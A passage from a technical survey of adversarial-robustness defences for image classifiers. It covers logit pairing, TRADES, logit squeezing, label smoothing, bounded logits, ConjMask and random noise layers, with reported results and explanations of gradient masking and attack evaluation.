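The designers acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that different, unreleased models had produced the published figures. They were still investigating those models when the re-test appeared. According to *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the code published with the re-test, the released network was a 50-layer ResNet for images of 64 by 64 pixels, whereas the 27.9% came from an Inception network. The re-test therefore refutes the claim only for the released model, but outsiders could not check the 27.9% without the other models. Li, Liang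 and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, describe logit pairing as an abandoned approach.

### Why the released model failed

Engstrom and colleagues compared ALP with the min-max objective of adversarial training, which trains the network only on attacked images. ALP's objective includes the loss on clean images. The released model departed further from the min-max objective than the recommended version did, because its training loss used only clean images and attacked images appeared only in the pairing term.

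They also criticised the targeted training attack. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets logits of 3 for cat, 2.5 for lynx and −4 for lorry. An attack targeting lorry may use up its perturbation budget raising a logit that starts seven points behind, so the network gets little training against the easy change to lynx. For the same reason, resisting random targets is easier than resisting an attack that may choose any wrong class.

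Finally, they plotted the loss around test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random pattern of +1s and −1s. Around some images, ALP had lowered the loss in a small area and made the surrounding surface bumpier. Attacks on the ALP model still succeeded but needed more steps than attacks on an ordinary network, and the original evaluation had apparently stopped them too early.

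More steps alone may not be enough on such a surface. Suppose the loss in one direction is 0.4 at the image, rises to 0.5 at a distance of 2/255, dips to 0.3 at 4/255 and then climbs to 3 at 16/255. In the opposite direction it never exceeds 0.5. An attack that starts at the image and takes steps of 1/255 will get stuck around the small peak at 2/255, however long it runs. A step of 5/255 would jump over the dip, and a random start could land beyond it. If starting points are spread evenly between −16/255 and 16/255, the probability of landing there is 12/32, and the probability that ten random starts all miss is below 1%. In an image with thousands of pixel values, good starting points can be much rarer.

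### What pairing adds to adversarial training

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) searched for the best PGD step size and number of steps, then restarted the attack many times. They also trained their own models with and without pairing, which the re-test had not done. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, their strongest attack took 400 steps of 4/255 from each of 100 starting points, with perturbations of up to 16/255. On MNIST, it took 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points, with perturbations of up to 76.5/255.

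The table gives per cent accuracy on 1,000 test images. "Clean" training uses no attacked images except in the pairing term, "mixed" training uses half clean and half attacked images, and "full" training uses only attacked images. The Tiny ImageNet models were trained on attacks that targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, while the test attack targeted random classes.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, no pairing | Clean accuracy, pairing | Strongest attack, no pairing | Strongest attack, pairing |
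|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.2 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 88.9 |
| MNIST, mixed | 99.1 | 98.3 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| MNIST, full | 98.9 | 98.4 | 88.0 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 83.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 73.8 | 70.4 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, full | 65.7 | 65.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean | 53.0 | 53.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, mixed | 46.3 | 45.2 | 9.4 | 13.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, full | 41.2 | 37.0 | 16.3 | 16.5 |

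Pairing improved every model trained on mixed batches, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. It did not help when every training image was attacked. The 0.2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet equals two images out of 1,000 and came with a 4.2-point drop in clean accuracy. When the test attack aimed at the least likely class instead of a random one, pairing lowered the accuracy of the fully adversarially trained model from 21.8% to 19.7%. These results suggest that pairing partly makes up for missing attacked images and adds little when all training images are attacked.

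On MNIST and CIFAR-10, pairing gave some robustness even to networks whose classification loss used only clean images. Such a network scored 10.7% on CIFAR-10, 3.4 points more than mixed-batch adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether pairing made the networks more robust or merely distorted the loss surface enough to hinder even their strongest attack. For the MNIST network trained on clean images with pairing, the loss peaked at each image they plotted. This gives an attack a poor starting point, yet the network withstood 10,000 restarts.

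They also tested a second model that ALP's designers had released, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet after training on the full ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under ten PGD steps from one starting point, compared with 25.5% for full adversarial training. With 400 larger steps its accuracy fell to 10.0%, and with 100 restarts to 3.6%, while the adversarially trained model kept 16.3%. The weak attack had therefore made the less robust model look more robust. Croce and Hein later cited this work when they argued against PGD's fixed step size.

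The Tiny ImageNet experiments partly support the criticism of targeted training. With mixed batches and no pairing, switching to an untargeted training attack raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 17.9% and clean accuracy from 46.3% to 54.7%. Adding pairing raised robust accuracy by another 2.2 points but lowered clean accuracy to 37.4%. With full adversarial training, however, the untargeted attack made results worse. Clean accuracy was only 19.6% and robust accuracy 12.5%, so the network evidently had not learned the task well.

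A follow-up, *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020), offers a possible reason for the loss of clean accuracy. It found that for a noticeable share of images, the pairing term is weighted too heavily and interferes with the classification loss.

### TRADES

TRADES also penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images, but it fared much better under independent testing. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derived it by splitting the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of images the network gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that a perturbation within the budget can push across a decision boundary. The paper's main CIFAR-10 model has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack, so its natural error is 15.08% and its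 boundary error is at least 31.84%.

TRADES has one term for each part:

CE(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for x, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much two such lists differ. The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In tests on a smaller network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

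The attack inside TRADES maximises the same divergence that training then reduces. ALP's attack optimises a different objective, such as the probability of a chosen wrong class, and the pairing term is then applied to the resulting image. Another image within the perturbation budget may have logits much further from those of the original. The TRADES attack also uses neither a target class nor the correct label. It must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the image itself.

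Comparing probabilities instead of logits ignores any constant added to every logit, which has no effect on the predicted class. In the example above, the clean logits 2, 1 and 0 and the attacked logits 1, 1.5 and 0 have a divergence of about 0.24. Adding 5 to every attacked logit leaves the probabilities and the divergence unchanged, but increases the logit distance from 1.12 to 8.44. ALP's designers thought that the extra constraint of matching logits might help training, and in their MNIST experiments ALP did better than a similar method based on the divergence.

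Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Accuracy was still 56.43% with 1,000 steps, whereas the ALP model's accuracy collapsed. AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08%. AutoAttack's random search alone left 59.43%, showing no sign of masking. The method also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a black-box contest on Tiny ImageNet with about 2,000 submissions.

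TRADES computes its classification loss on clean images only, so keeping the clean loss cannot alone explain ALP's failure. The mismatch between attack and penalty is a more plausible explanation, but these results do not isolate its effect. Among Mosbach and colleagues' models, those trained on clean images with pairing and an untargeted attack are the most similar to TRADES. A network trained this way was the most robust of their CIFAR-10 models, but on Tiny ImageNet its accuracy under attack was only 1.4%.

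Penalising differences between outputs can lead to masking even with a matching attack. Li and colleagues trained TRADES repeatedly on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. One normal run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Random search alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, well below the 28.7% under PGD, a clear sign of masking.

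A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under random search. With β = 3 and batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs were unstable. With β = 1, all ten were unstable, and with β = 6, the value used for the 53.08% result on CIFAR-10, none were. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made instability more common.

Li and colleagues trace the instability to the divergence term, which compares two outputs of the network instead of comparing the attacked output with the correct label. The network can reduce this term by making the training attack ineffective. When masking set in, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, much as it does in catastrophic overfitting. Some runs recovered without intervention. For the others, Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how well the attack converges during training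 and adding Gaussian noise to the images when it converges poorly.

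## Logit squeezing, clean logit pairing and label smoothing

Clean logit pairing began as a control experiment in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). To test how much of their main method's effect came from matching each image with its own attacked version, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow also trained networks to give similar logits to two clean images picked at random, which usually belonged to different classes. These networks resisted attacks on MNIST and SVHN surprisingly well. The team guessed that pairing worked by making the logits smaller and the network less confident. To test this, they penalised large logits directly, a method they called logit squeezing. Neither method runs an attack during training, so both add almost no computation to ordinary training.

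### Three ways to restrain the logits

With z(x) for the list of logits and λ for the strength of the penalty, the two objectives are

logit squeezing: CE(x, y) + λ‖z(x)‖

clean logit pairing: CE(x, y) + λ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

where x′ is another clean training image. Some versions square the norm.

Label smoothing is older and changes the training labels instead of adding a term. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the targets become

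correct class: 1 − α + α/K

each other class: α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

Ordinary cross-entropy always falls as the gap between the correct logit and the others widens. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) prove in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* that if a network can produce any logits for each training image, the loss has no minimum at finite logits. Label smoothing and logit squeezing both create such a minimum. With the smoothed targets above, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other by log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. With two classes and a squeezing penalty of 0.05 times the squared norm, the loss is lowest when the logits are about 1.06 and −1.06, a gap of 2.1.

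Label smoothing limits only the differences between logits, while logit squeezing penalises their size. Logits of 1,004.5 for the correct class and 1,000 for each of the others would satisfy label smoothing perfectly but incur a large squeezing penalty.

The first results looked competitive with adversarial training. On MNIST, at a budget of 76.5/255, logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, while adversarial training kept 93.2%. On SVHN, at 12/255, clean logit pairing kept 39.1% under ten-step PGD, while adversarial training kept 44.4%. The best clean-pairing results depended on adding Gaussian noise to the training images, and the MNIST squeezing runs also used it. Noise alone gave about 25% accuracy on MNIST. Label smoothing did much worse on ImageNet, where Kannan and colleagues measured 1.6% accuracy under PGD.

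### The gap divided by the gradient difference

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, offered a reason why restraining the logits might help. They estimated the smallest l-infinity change that moves an image from its correct class y to a rival class r as

ε_L = (z_y − z_r) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_r‖₁

where the bottom line adds up the absolute differences between the two logits' gradients over all pixel values. This is the ratio of margin to slope for a linear classifier, applied to a network as if its logits were straight lines.

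The estimate closely predicts accuracy under one-step attacks on CIFAR-10. For an adversarially trained network with a budget of 8/255, it predicts 54.97%, while measured accuracy under FGSM is between 55.57% and 56.22%, depending on the loss the attack uses. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD is only about 46%, because the estimate uses the slope at the image and does not account for how the slope changes within the budget. On MNIST, where the budget is far larger, it predicts 56.73% for an adversarially trained network whose measured accuracy under attack is more than 95%.

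A network can raise ε_L by widening the logit gap, by shrinking the gradients, or by making the two gradients more alike, so that a perturbation that lowers the correct logit lowers the rival too. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrows the logit gap but shrinks the gradient difference much more, so the ratio of the gap to the gradient difference rises. They then asked whether narrowing the gap directly, with a penalty that takes little compute, would shrink the gradients in the same way.

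A logit penalty does not necessarily increase ε_L, the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient difference. If the gap is 3 and the gradient difference is 100, ε_L is 0.03, just under 8/255. Dividing every logit by ten reduces the gap to 0.3 and the gradient difference to 10, but leaves ε_L unchanged. A network can reduce the penalty this way, by scaling down its last layer, without moving any decision boundary. The penalty helps only if it also changes the function in some way other than rescaling it.

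When Shafahi and colleagues trained MNIST networks with label smoothing and no noise, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 0.00% at each of three smoothing strengths. Smoothing reduced the gradient difference, but the logit gap collapsed, which cancelled the benefit completely. Logit squeezing without noise also gave 0.00%, although that network had not learned the task properly and classified only 64.14% of clean digits correctly.

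Adding Gaussian noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changed the result. Noise alone gave about 11% accuracy under the same attack. Adding label smoothing (α = 0.5) raised this to 79.12%, and adding squeezing instead raised it to 79.13%. Adversarial training was still well ahead, at 93.20%. The gradients now shrank far more than the logit gap, and under squeezing the gap widened, which simple rescaling cannot produce.

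In Shafahi and colleagues' explanation of the combination, a logit penalty alone constrains the network only at training images, while an attack moves to points near them. Adding noise applies the penalty at those nearby points too. In their MNIST networks, both combinations also left roughly 400 of the 1,024 units in the second-to-last layer inactive, as adversarial training did. These similarities suggest that combining noise with a logit penalty reproduces some effects of adversarial training, but they don't show that the network resists a strong attack.

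### Larger steps and thousands of restarts

Mosbach and colleagues attacked both of the methods that Kannan's team had proposed as alternatives that needed less computation. No squeezed or clean-paired network was publicly available, so they trained their own, with Gaussian noise as the original recipe required. They used the same attacks as for adversarial logit pairing, with up to 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Each step on MNIST was 50/255, almost two thirds of the perturbation budget. The default attack took 40 steps of 2.55/255 on MNIST and ten steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

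The table shows accuracy in per cent, with budgets of 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training here uses only attacked images.

| Dataset and training | Clean | SPSA | Default PGD | Larger and more steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 98.8 | 54.1 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 98.8 | 44.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9 | 92.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
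| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 81.7 | 13.6 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 73.9 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looks 11 points more robust than adversarial training under the default attack, but it is five points less robust under the strongest attack. On Tiny ImageNet, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing kept about 12% accuracy under the default attack and less than 1% under the strongest, while adversarial training kept 16.3%.

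This happens because both penalties can leave many local maxima in the loss surface, as plots of the loss around test images showed. A gradient attack gets stuck at these maxima unless it takes large steps or restarts elsewhere. Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss from each of 10,000 restarts on single MNIST digits. For some digits, only a few starting points led to a loss above 2.3. Above that level, the correct class has a probability below 10%, so another of the ten classes must be ahead. If one start in a thousand succeeds, a single run misses the adversarial example 99.9% of the time, 1,000 runs miss it 37% of the time, and 10,000 runs miss it about 0.005% of the time.

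On the squeezed MNIST network, accuracy was 54.1% under SPSA and 39.0% under one run of the tuned PGD attack, so the usual check for masking would have suggested there was none, even though the true robust accuracy was at most 5.0%. Like PGD, SPSA climbs the loss in small steps and can get stuck at the same local maxima. Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA only once per image.

An attack with 10,000 restarts of 200 steps each needs two million gradient computations per image. This is practical for a small MNIST network but not for a large ImageNet one, so when a defence works only against attacks with fewer restarts or steps, its weakness is hardest to detect on the largest networks.

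### Logit scale and the DLR loss

Very large logits can stop an attack even when no local maximum blocks it, because they make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. With two classes, that gradient multiplies ∇z_y by p_y − 1 and ∇z_r by p_r. For logits of 3 and 0, p_y is 0.953 and the two coefficients are −0.047 and 0.047. For logits of 30 and 0, the decision is the same, but p_y differs from 1 by only 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, so the first coefficient becomes exactly zero and the gradient no longer contains any information about how to lower the correct logit. The second coefficient is tiny but not zero, so an attack that uses only the gradient's sign can still follow it. Once the gap between the logits exceeds about 104, that coefficient also rounds to zero and the attack cannot move.

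Defensive distillation, proposed by Papernot and colleagues in 2016, is the best-known precedent. It trains one network on another's output probabilities, dividing the logits by a large constant during training but not afterwards. The finished network's logits are therefore far larger than training required, and its cross-entropy gradients almost vanish. Carlini and Wagner soon defeated the defence with attacks that optimise the logits themselves. According to Shafahi and colleagues, label smoothing entered the study of adversarial examples as a computationally light replacement for defensive distillation.

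Carlini and Wagner's loss is simply the rival's lead over the correct class:

CW = −z_y + max over i ≠ y of z_i

Its gradient does not fade as the network becomes more confident. But its value still grows and shrinks with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient as well. For AutoAttack they therefore divided by a second difference between logits, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

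DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Take logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct. The top line is 5 − 3 = 2 and the bottom line 5 − 1 = 4, so the loss is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten gives −20/40, which is −0.5 again, and adding 7 to each of them changes neither difference. The cross-entropy loss, by contrast, falls from 0.14 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when the logits grow tenfold. If an attack changes the logits to 3, 4 and 1, the DLR loss becomes 1/3, and a positive value always means that the network's answer is wrong.

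The formula needs at least three classes. AutoAttack uses a version that targets one wrong class t at a time and needs four:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

Croce and Hein compared the three untargeted losses on 43 defended models. Average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, accuracy was up to 21 points higher with the CW loss than with DLR, and at most 5 points lower.

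Restarting a cross-entropy attack does not help much if the gradient has rounded to zero everywhere. A squeezed network avoids this problem because its logits are small. Attacks on it fail mainly because they get stuck in local maxima, which changing the loss does not remove, so an evaluator who only switches to a scale-free loss may still overestimate its robustness.

### Strong penalties with heavy noise

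Shafahi and colleagues used much stronger settings on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. They trained a 28-layer WideResNet with noise of up to 40/255 and, in the most aggressive label smoothing runs, α = 0.95. With ten classes, the target probabilities are then 14.5% for the correct class and 9.5% for each of the others, so the optimal logit gap is only 0.42. The comparison includes Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The budget is 8/255, and the figures are per cent accuracy.

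| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20, cross-entropy | PGD-20, CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, noise 30/255 | 90.70 | 64.77 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| Squeezing, noise 20/255 | 92.68 | 76.37 | 52.55 | 48.78 |
| Squeezing, noise 30/255 | 90.49 | 72.08 | 52.30 | 49.73 |
| Adversarial training | 87.25 | 56.22 | 45.84 | 46.90 |

On these figures, squeezing beats adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. It also took less computation. Shafahi and colleagues count 160,000 iterations for the squeezing runs and the equivalent of 640,000 ordinary iterations for the adversarially trained model.

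Some results in the table also call for caution. With the cross-entropy loss, the squeezed networks' accuracy is 20 to 24 points higher under FGSM than under PGD, compared with about ten points for the adversarially trained network. This suggests that the loss of the squeezed networks curves more sharply. Accuracy with label smoothing falls by 13 points when PGD uses the CW loss instead of cross-entropy, while adversarial training shows no such drop. In one longer run with more noise, the drop was 27.5 points, from 46.82% to 19.27%.

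Logit squeezing lost its lead when the attack ran for more steps. Shafahi and colleagues used the CW loss to attack the network trained with noise of 30/255, and its accuracy fell from 49.73% at 20 steps to 45.33% at 40, 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. They acknowledge that the network is less robust than adversarial training against such a strong attack, although their abstract says that the method often exceeds adversarial training. The accuracy at 1,000 steps is already below the 44.04% that Madry and colleagues' model keeps under the full AutoAttack.

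Nine restarts of the cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.86%, but they used neither the CW loss nor the extra steps. Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the loss around eight images and found no sign of a distorted surface. Each plot shows two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so it could easily miss the peaks that stop an attack.

In another check, they enlarged the perturbation budget until the attack reduced accuracy to 0.00%, to show that the gradients still worked. This rules out only complete gradient masking. At 128/255 or more, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Success at that budget is therefore weak evidence that PGD finds the adversarial examples that exist at 8/255.

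The CIFAR-100 result also depends on the baseline. A squeezed network kept 26.00% accuracy under 200-step PGD and an adversarially trained one kept 16.50%, but the adversarial training used an attack of only two steps. Most of the speed advantage also disappeared, since squeezing took 28.8 hours and this weak form of adversarial training took 34.3. When the attack went from 20 steps to 200, the squeezed network lost 4.9 points and the adversarially trained one lost 0.6. The team reported only cross-entropy attacks for this comparison.

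Shafahi and colleagues make a better case for logit squeezing in the black-box setting. They made adversarial images using a public adversarially trained network and tested their own networks on them. The squeezed network with the lighter noise kept about 71% accuracy, compared with a reported 63% to 64% for adversarial training. An attacker with access to neither the weights nor the outputs would therefore do less damage to the squeezed network, though one who can query it has stronger attacks available.

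Mosbach and colleagues' results do not show how well this recipe would withstand an attack with thousands of restarts, because their CIFAR-10 network was smaller, their attack budget was twice as large, and they apparently used about half as much noise.

### Bounded logits and adversarial training

Kanai and colleagues found that passing logits through a bounded function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) before the softmax keeps them small but doesn't make the network robust. Training can still reduce the loss by pushing the output for the correct class closer to tanh's upper limit of 1 and the others closer to its lower limit of −1, so the values that enter the function, which they call pre-logits, grow without limit. In their tests, networks with small logits but large pre-logits were vulnerable to adversarial examples.

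Their bounded logit function follows tanh closely but turns back instead of levelling off:

g(z) = 2[zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)²] − 1

where σ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It peaks at about 1.2 when z is about 2.4 and then sinks towards 1, with the mirror image for negative inputs. Pushing z beyond 2.4 no longer lowers the loss, so the pre-logits stay finite too. A fixed constant sets the scale of the output. When the team let training choose this constant, it grew and the benefit disappeared.

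Kanai and colleagues tested the function, squeezing and label smoothing on an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without Gaussian noise. The Auto-PGD attacks had five restarts. All figures are per cent accuracy.

| Training | Square Attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary + squeezing | 20.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
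| Ordinary + label smoothing | 27.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary + bounded function | 31.7 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 54.5 | 48.6 | 46.1 |
| Adversarial + squeezing | 55.4 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Adversarial + label smoothing | 55.6 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| Adversarial + bounded function | 53.8 | 51.5 | 46.2 |
| TRADES | 55.3 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

Without adversarial training, all three methods look moderately robust to Square Attack. Because Square Attack uses no gradients, Kanai and colleagues inferred that logit regularisation does more than mask gradients. But a limited random search can fail on an image where a better attack easily succeeds, and the targeted attack succeeded on every image. Kanai and colleagues report this result in their appendix and concede that, without adversarial training, the methods are not robust enough against strong attacks. They still recommend the methods for weaker threat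 models, such as black-box attacks.

With adversarial training, the bounded function adds 2.9 points under cross-entropy but only 0.1 under the targeted DLR attack. On a larger WideResNet, it adds 2.8 points under cross-entropy and loses 0.6 under targeted DLR. Most of its apparent benefit therefore depends on which loss the attacker chooses. Under targeted DLR, squeezing and label smoothing do slightly better on the smaller network, with gains of 1.3 and 1.5 points, but on the larger one squeezing loses 0.2 points and label smoothing gains 0.4. Differences this small may be chance, since the team trained each setting once for these tests and chose the best penalty strength separately for each attack. TRADES beat all of these methods under targeted DLR on both networks.

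Kanai and colleagues also describe earlier work by Summers and Dinneen (2019), who combined label smoothing and logit pairing with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Summers and Dinneen found that label smoothing narrows the range of the logits much as squeezing does. In the ImageNet test where label smoothing scored 1.6%, mixup alone scored 0.1%.

### A masking defence that needed a logit penalty

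Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, use a logit penalty to repair another defence that takes little compute. Their theory, modelled on the uncertainty relation in quantum mechanics, leads them to measure how closely an image aligns with its own loss gradient, and they try to weaken this alignment during training. Their method, ConjMask, starts from an ordinarily trained network and picks out images that it gets wrong or classifies with very low confidence. It normalises the pixel values and the gradient, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding gradient entry, and replaces the pixels with the largest products by random values. The network then trains on the altered images, but images are left unaltered at test time.

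These are the results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| ConjMask | 85.27 | 77.55 | 77.02 | 1.28 |
| ConjMask + logit penalty | 87.64 | 62.71 | 36.92 | 43.29 |
| TRADES | 74.57 | 44.14 | 43.92 | 42.27 |

ConjMask kept 77% accuracy under cross-entropy attacks but 1.28% under the DLR attack. If the team had tested it with cross-entropy attacks alone, it would have appeared more robust than every model in RobustBench's published CIFAR-10 table.

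The added penalty is the variance of the logits, which is 8/3 for logits of 5, 3 and 1. Unlike the squeezing penalty, it does not change when the same constant is added to every logit. Adding it raised accuracy under the DLR attack to 43.29%, slightly above TRADES. Smaller logits alone cannot explain the rise, because the DLR loss does not change when all the logits shrink by the same factor.

The variance penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because Zhang, Lou and their colleagues added a second term at the same time and did not report a run with the penalty alone. The second term pulls the prediction for a masked image towards the prediction for a blank image of the same average brightness. A blank image contains nothing to recognise, so this term probably also makes the network less confident.

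The combined method's robust accuracy is at most 36.92%, the lower of its two Auto-PGD results. TRADES has a higher upper bound, 42.27%, but its clean accuracy is much lower and it took about three times as long to train. The combined method's accuracy is also 26 points lower under Auto-PGD than under PGD-20, although both attacks use cross-entropy, while the difference for TRADES is 0.2 points. When a better choice of step size makes that much difference, the simpler attack is probably getting stuck on the loss surface, as happened with the squeezed networks.

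The repair worked less well on other architectures. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, the two added terms raised accuracy under DLR from 0.20% to 28.36% but lowered accuracy under cross-entropy from 68.28% to 21.89%. On a small vision transformer, accuracy under DLR rose by only two percentage points and accuracy under cross-entropy fell by half.

The team ran only these two parts of AutoAttack and say they do not claim an evaluation with the full set. Their results omit Square Attack, repeated random restarts and the targeted DLR attack, which reduced the accuracy of Kanai and colleagues' logit-regularised networks to zero. They present the method as a test of their theory, not as a tuned defence.

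## Trained noise layers: Random Self-Ensemble and Parametric Noise Injection

Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) and Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) add noise inside the network and keep it there at inference, so the same image gives slightly different logits on every pass. Logit squeezing also needs Gaussian noise, but only in the training images.

### Random Self-Ensemble

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) places a noise layer before every convolution. The layer adds independent Gaussian noise to each value. The standard deviation is 0.2 before the first convolution, where the values are pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.1 before all the others. The network trains with new noise at every update. At inference it classifies the image several times with new noise each time, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class with the largest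 total. One set of weights thus acts as an ensemble, with one member per pass. Accuracy levelled off at about ten passes, although the main experiments used 50.

The noise has to be present during training. When Liu and colleagues added it only at inference, accuracy on clean images fell to about 20%. When they trained with noise but switched it off at inference, the network did worse under weak attacks than the full method, which uses noise at both stages.

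Training lowers the average loss of single noisy passes, while inference uses the average probability across passes. The average loss is never smaller than the loss of the average probability, so training lowers an upper bound on the ensemble's loss. For example, if two passes assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average loss is 0.40, while the loss of their average probability, 0.7, is 0.36.

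Liu and colleagues tested RSE with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which has no fixed perturbation budget. It minimises

c · g(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

where g is positive until the network misclassifies x′. A larger c makes the attack care more about success and less about keeping the change small. They adapted the objective to RSE's randomness. The table shows accuracy in per cent at five values of c, on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network that reaches about 92% without an attack.

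| Training | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 90.00 | 86.06 | 79.44 | 67.19 | 34.75 |
| Input noise in training, bounded activation | 75.06 | 47.93 | 30.94 | 20.69 | 13.50 |
| Defensive distillation | 49.88 | 17.69 | 4.56 | 3.13 | 1.44 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 27.00 | 9.81 | 4.13 | 3.69 | 1.44 |
| No defence | 30.38 | 8.93 | 5.06 | 3.56 | 2.19 |

The abstract compares RSE's 86% with 48% for the best previous defence, but that comparison leaves out PGD adversarial training. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that PGD training was slightly more robust than RSE but took about ten times as long. The FGSM baseline in the table was weak because it was trained on one-step perturbations of 0.1 to 0.3, several times the usual 8/255.

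Averaging many passes helps only when most of them are right. The 50-pass ensemble beat a single pass by about eight points for c below 0.4 but did worse for c above 1. In a two-class vote, for example, a majority of 51 independent passes is right about 93% of the time if each pass is right 60% of the time, but only about 7% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

### What training with noise does to the loss

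Let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. To second order,

ℓ(x + η) ≈ ℓ(x) + ηᵀ∇ℓ(x) + ½ ηᵀHη

The noise averages zero, so the middle term vanishes on average. In the last term, the products η_iη_j average zero for two different pixels and σ² for the same pixel, which leaves only the diagonal of the input Hessian:

E[ℓ(x + η)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) · trace(H)

For the one-pixel loss 0.4 + 2t + 5t², the second derivative is 10, and noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average loss at t = 0 from 0.4 to 0.45. Liu and colleagues derive the same formula for noise throughout the network, where H also covers the network's internal values.

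Noise training is therefore a curvature penalty, but a looser one than CURE's. It penalises the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, while CURE aims to penalise the sum of their squares. Upward curvature in some directions can cancel downward curvature in others in the trace, but not in the sum of squares. For example, eigenvalues of 3 and −3 give a trace of zero but a sum of squares of 18.

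Liu and colleagues go further and claim that RSE is equivalent to penalising the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss. They assume that the loss is convex, which rules out negative Hessian eigenvalues, and substitute the largest eigenvalue for the Lipschitz constant. But the largest eigenvalue limits how fast the slope changes, so even a steep loss has a Hessian trace of zero if it is perfectly linear.

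The claim is partly true for cross-entropy. For the linear classifier with two classes, the trace is p(1 − p)‖w‖², which grows with the slope of the score. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks the trace as the network becomes confident, so noise training flattens the score mainly around images the network is unsure about. The expansion also assumes small noise, but RSE's input noise of 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times the usual attack budget.

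### Random directions and worst-case directions

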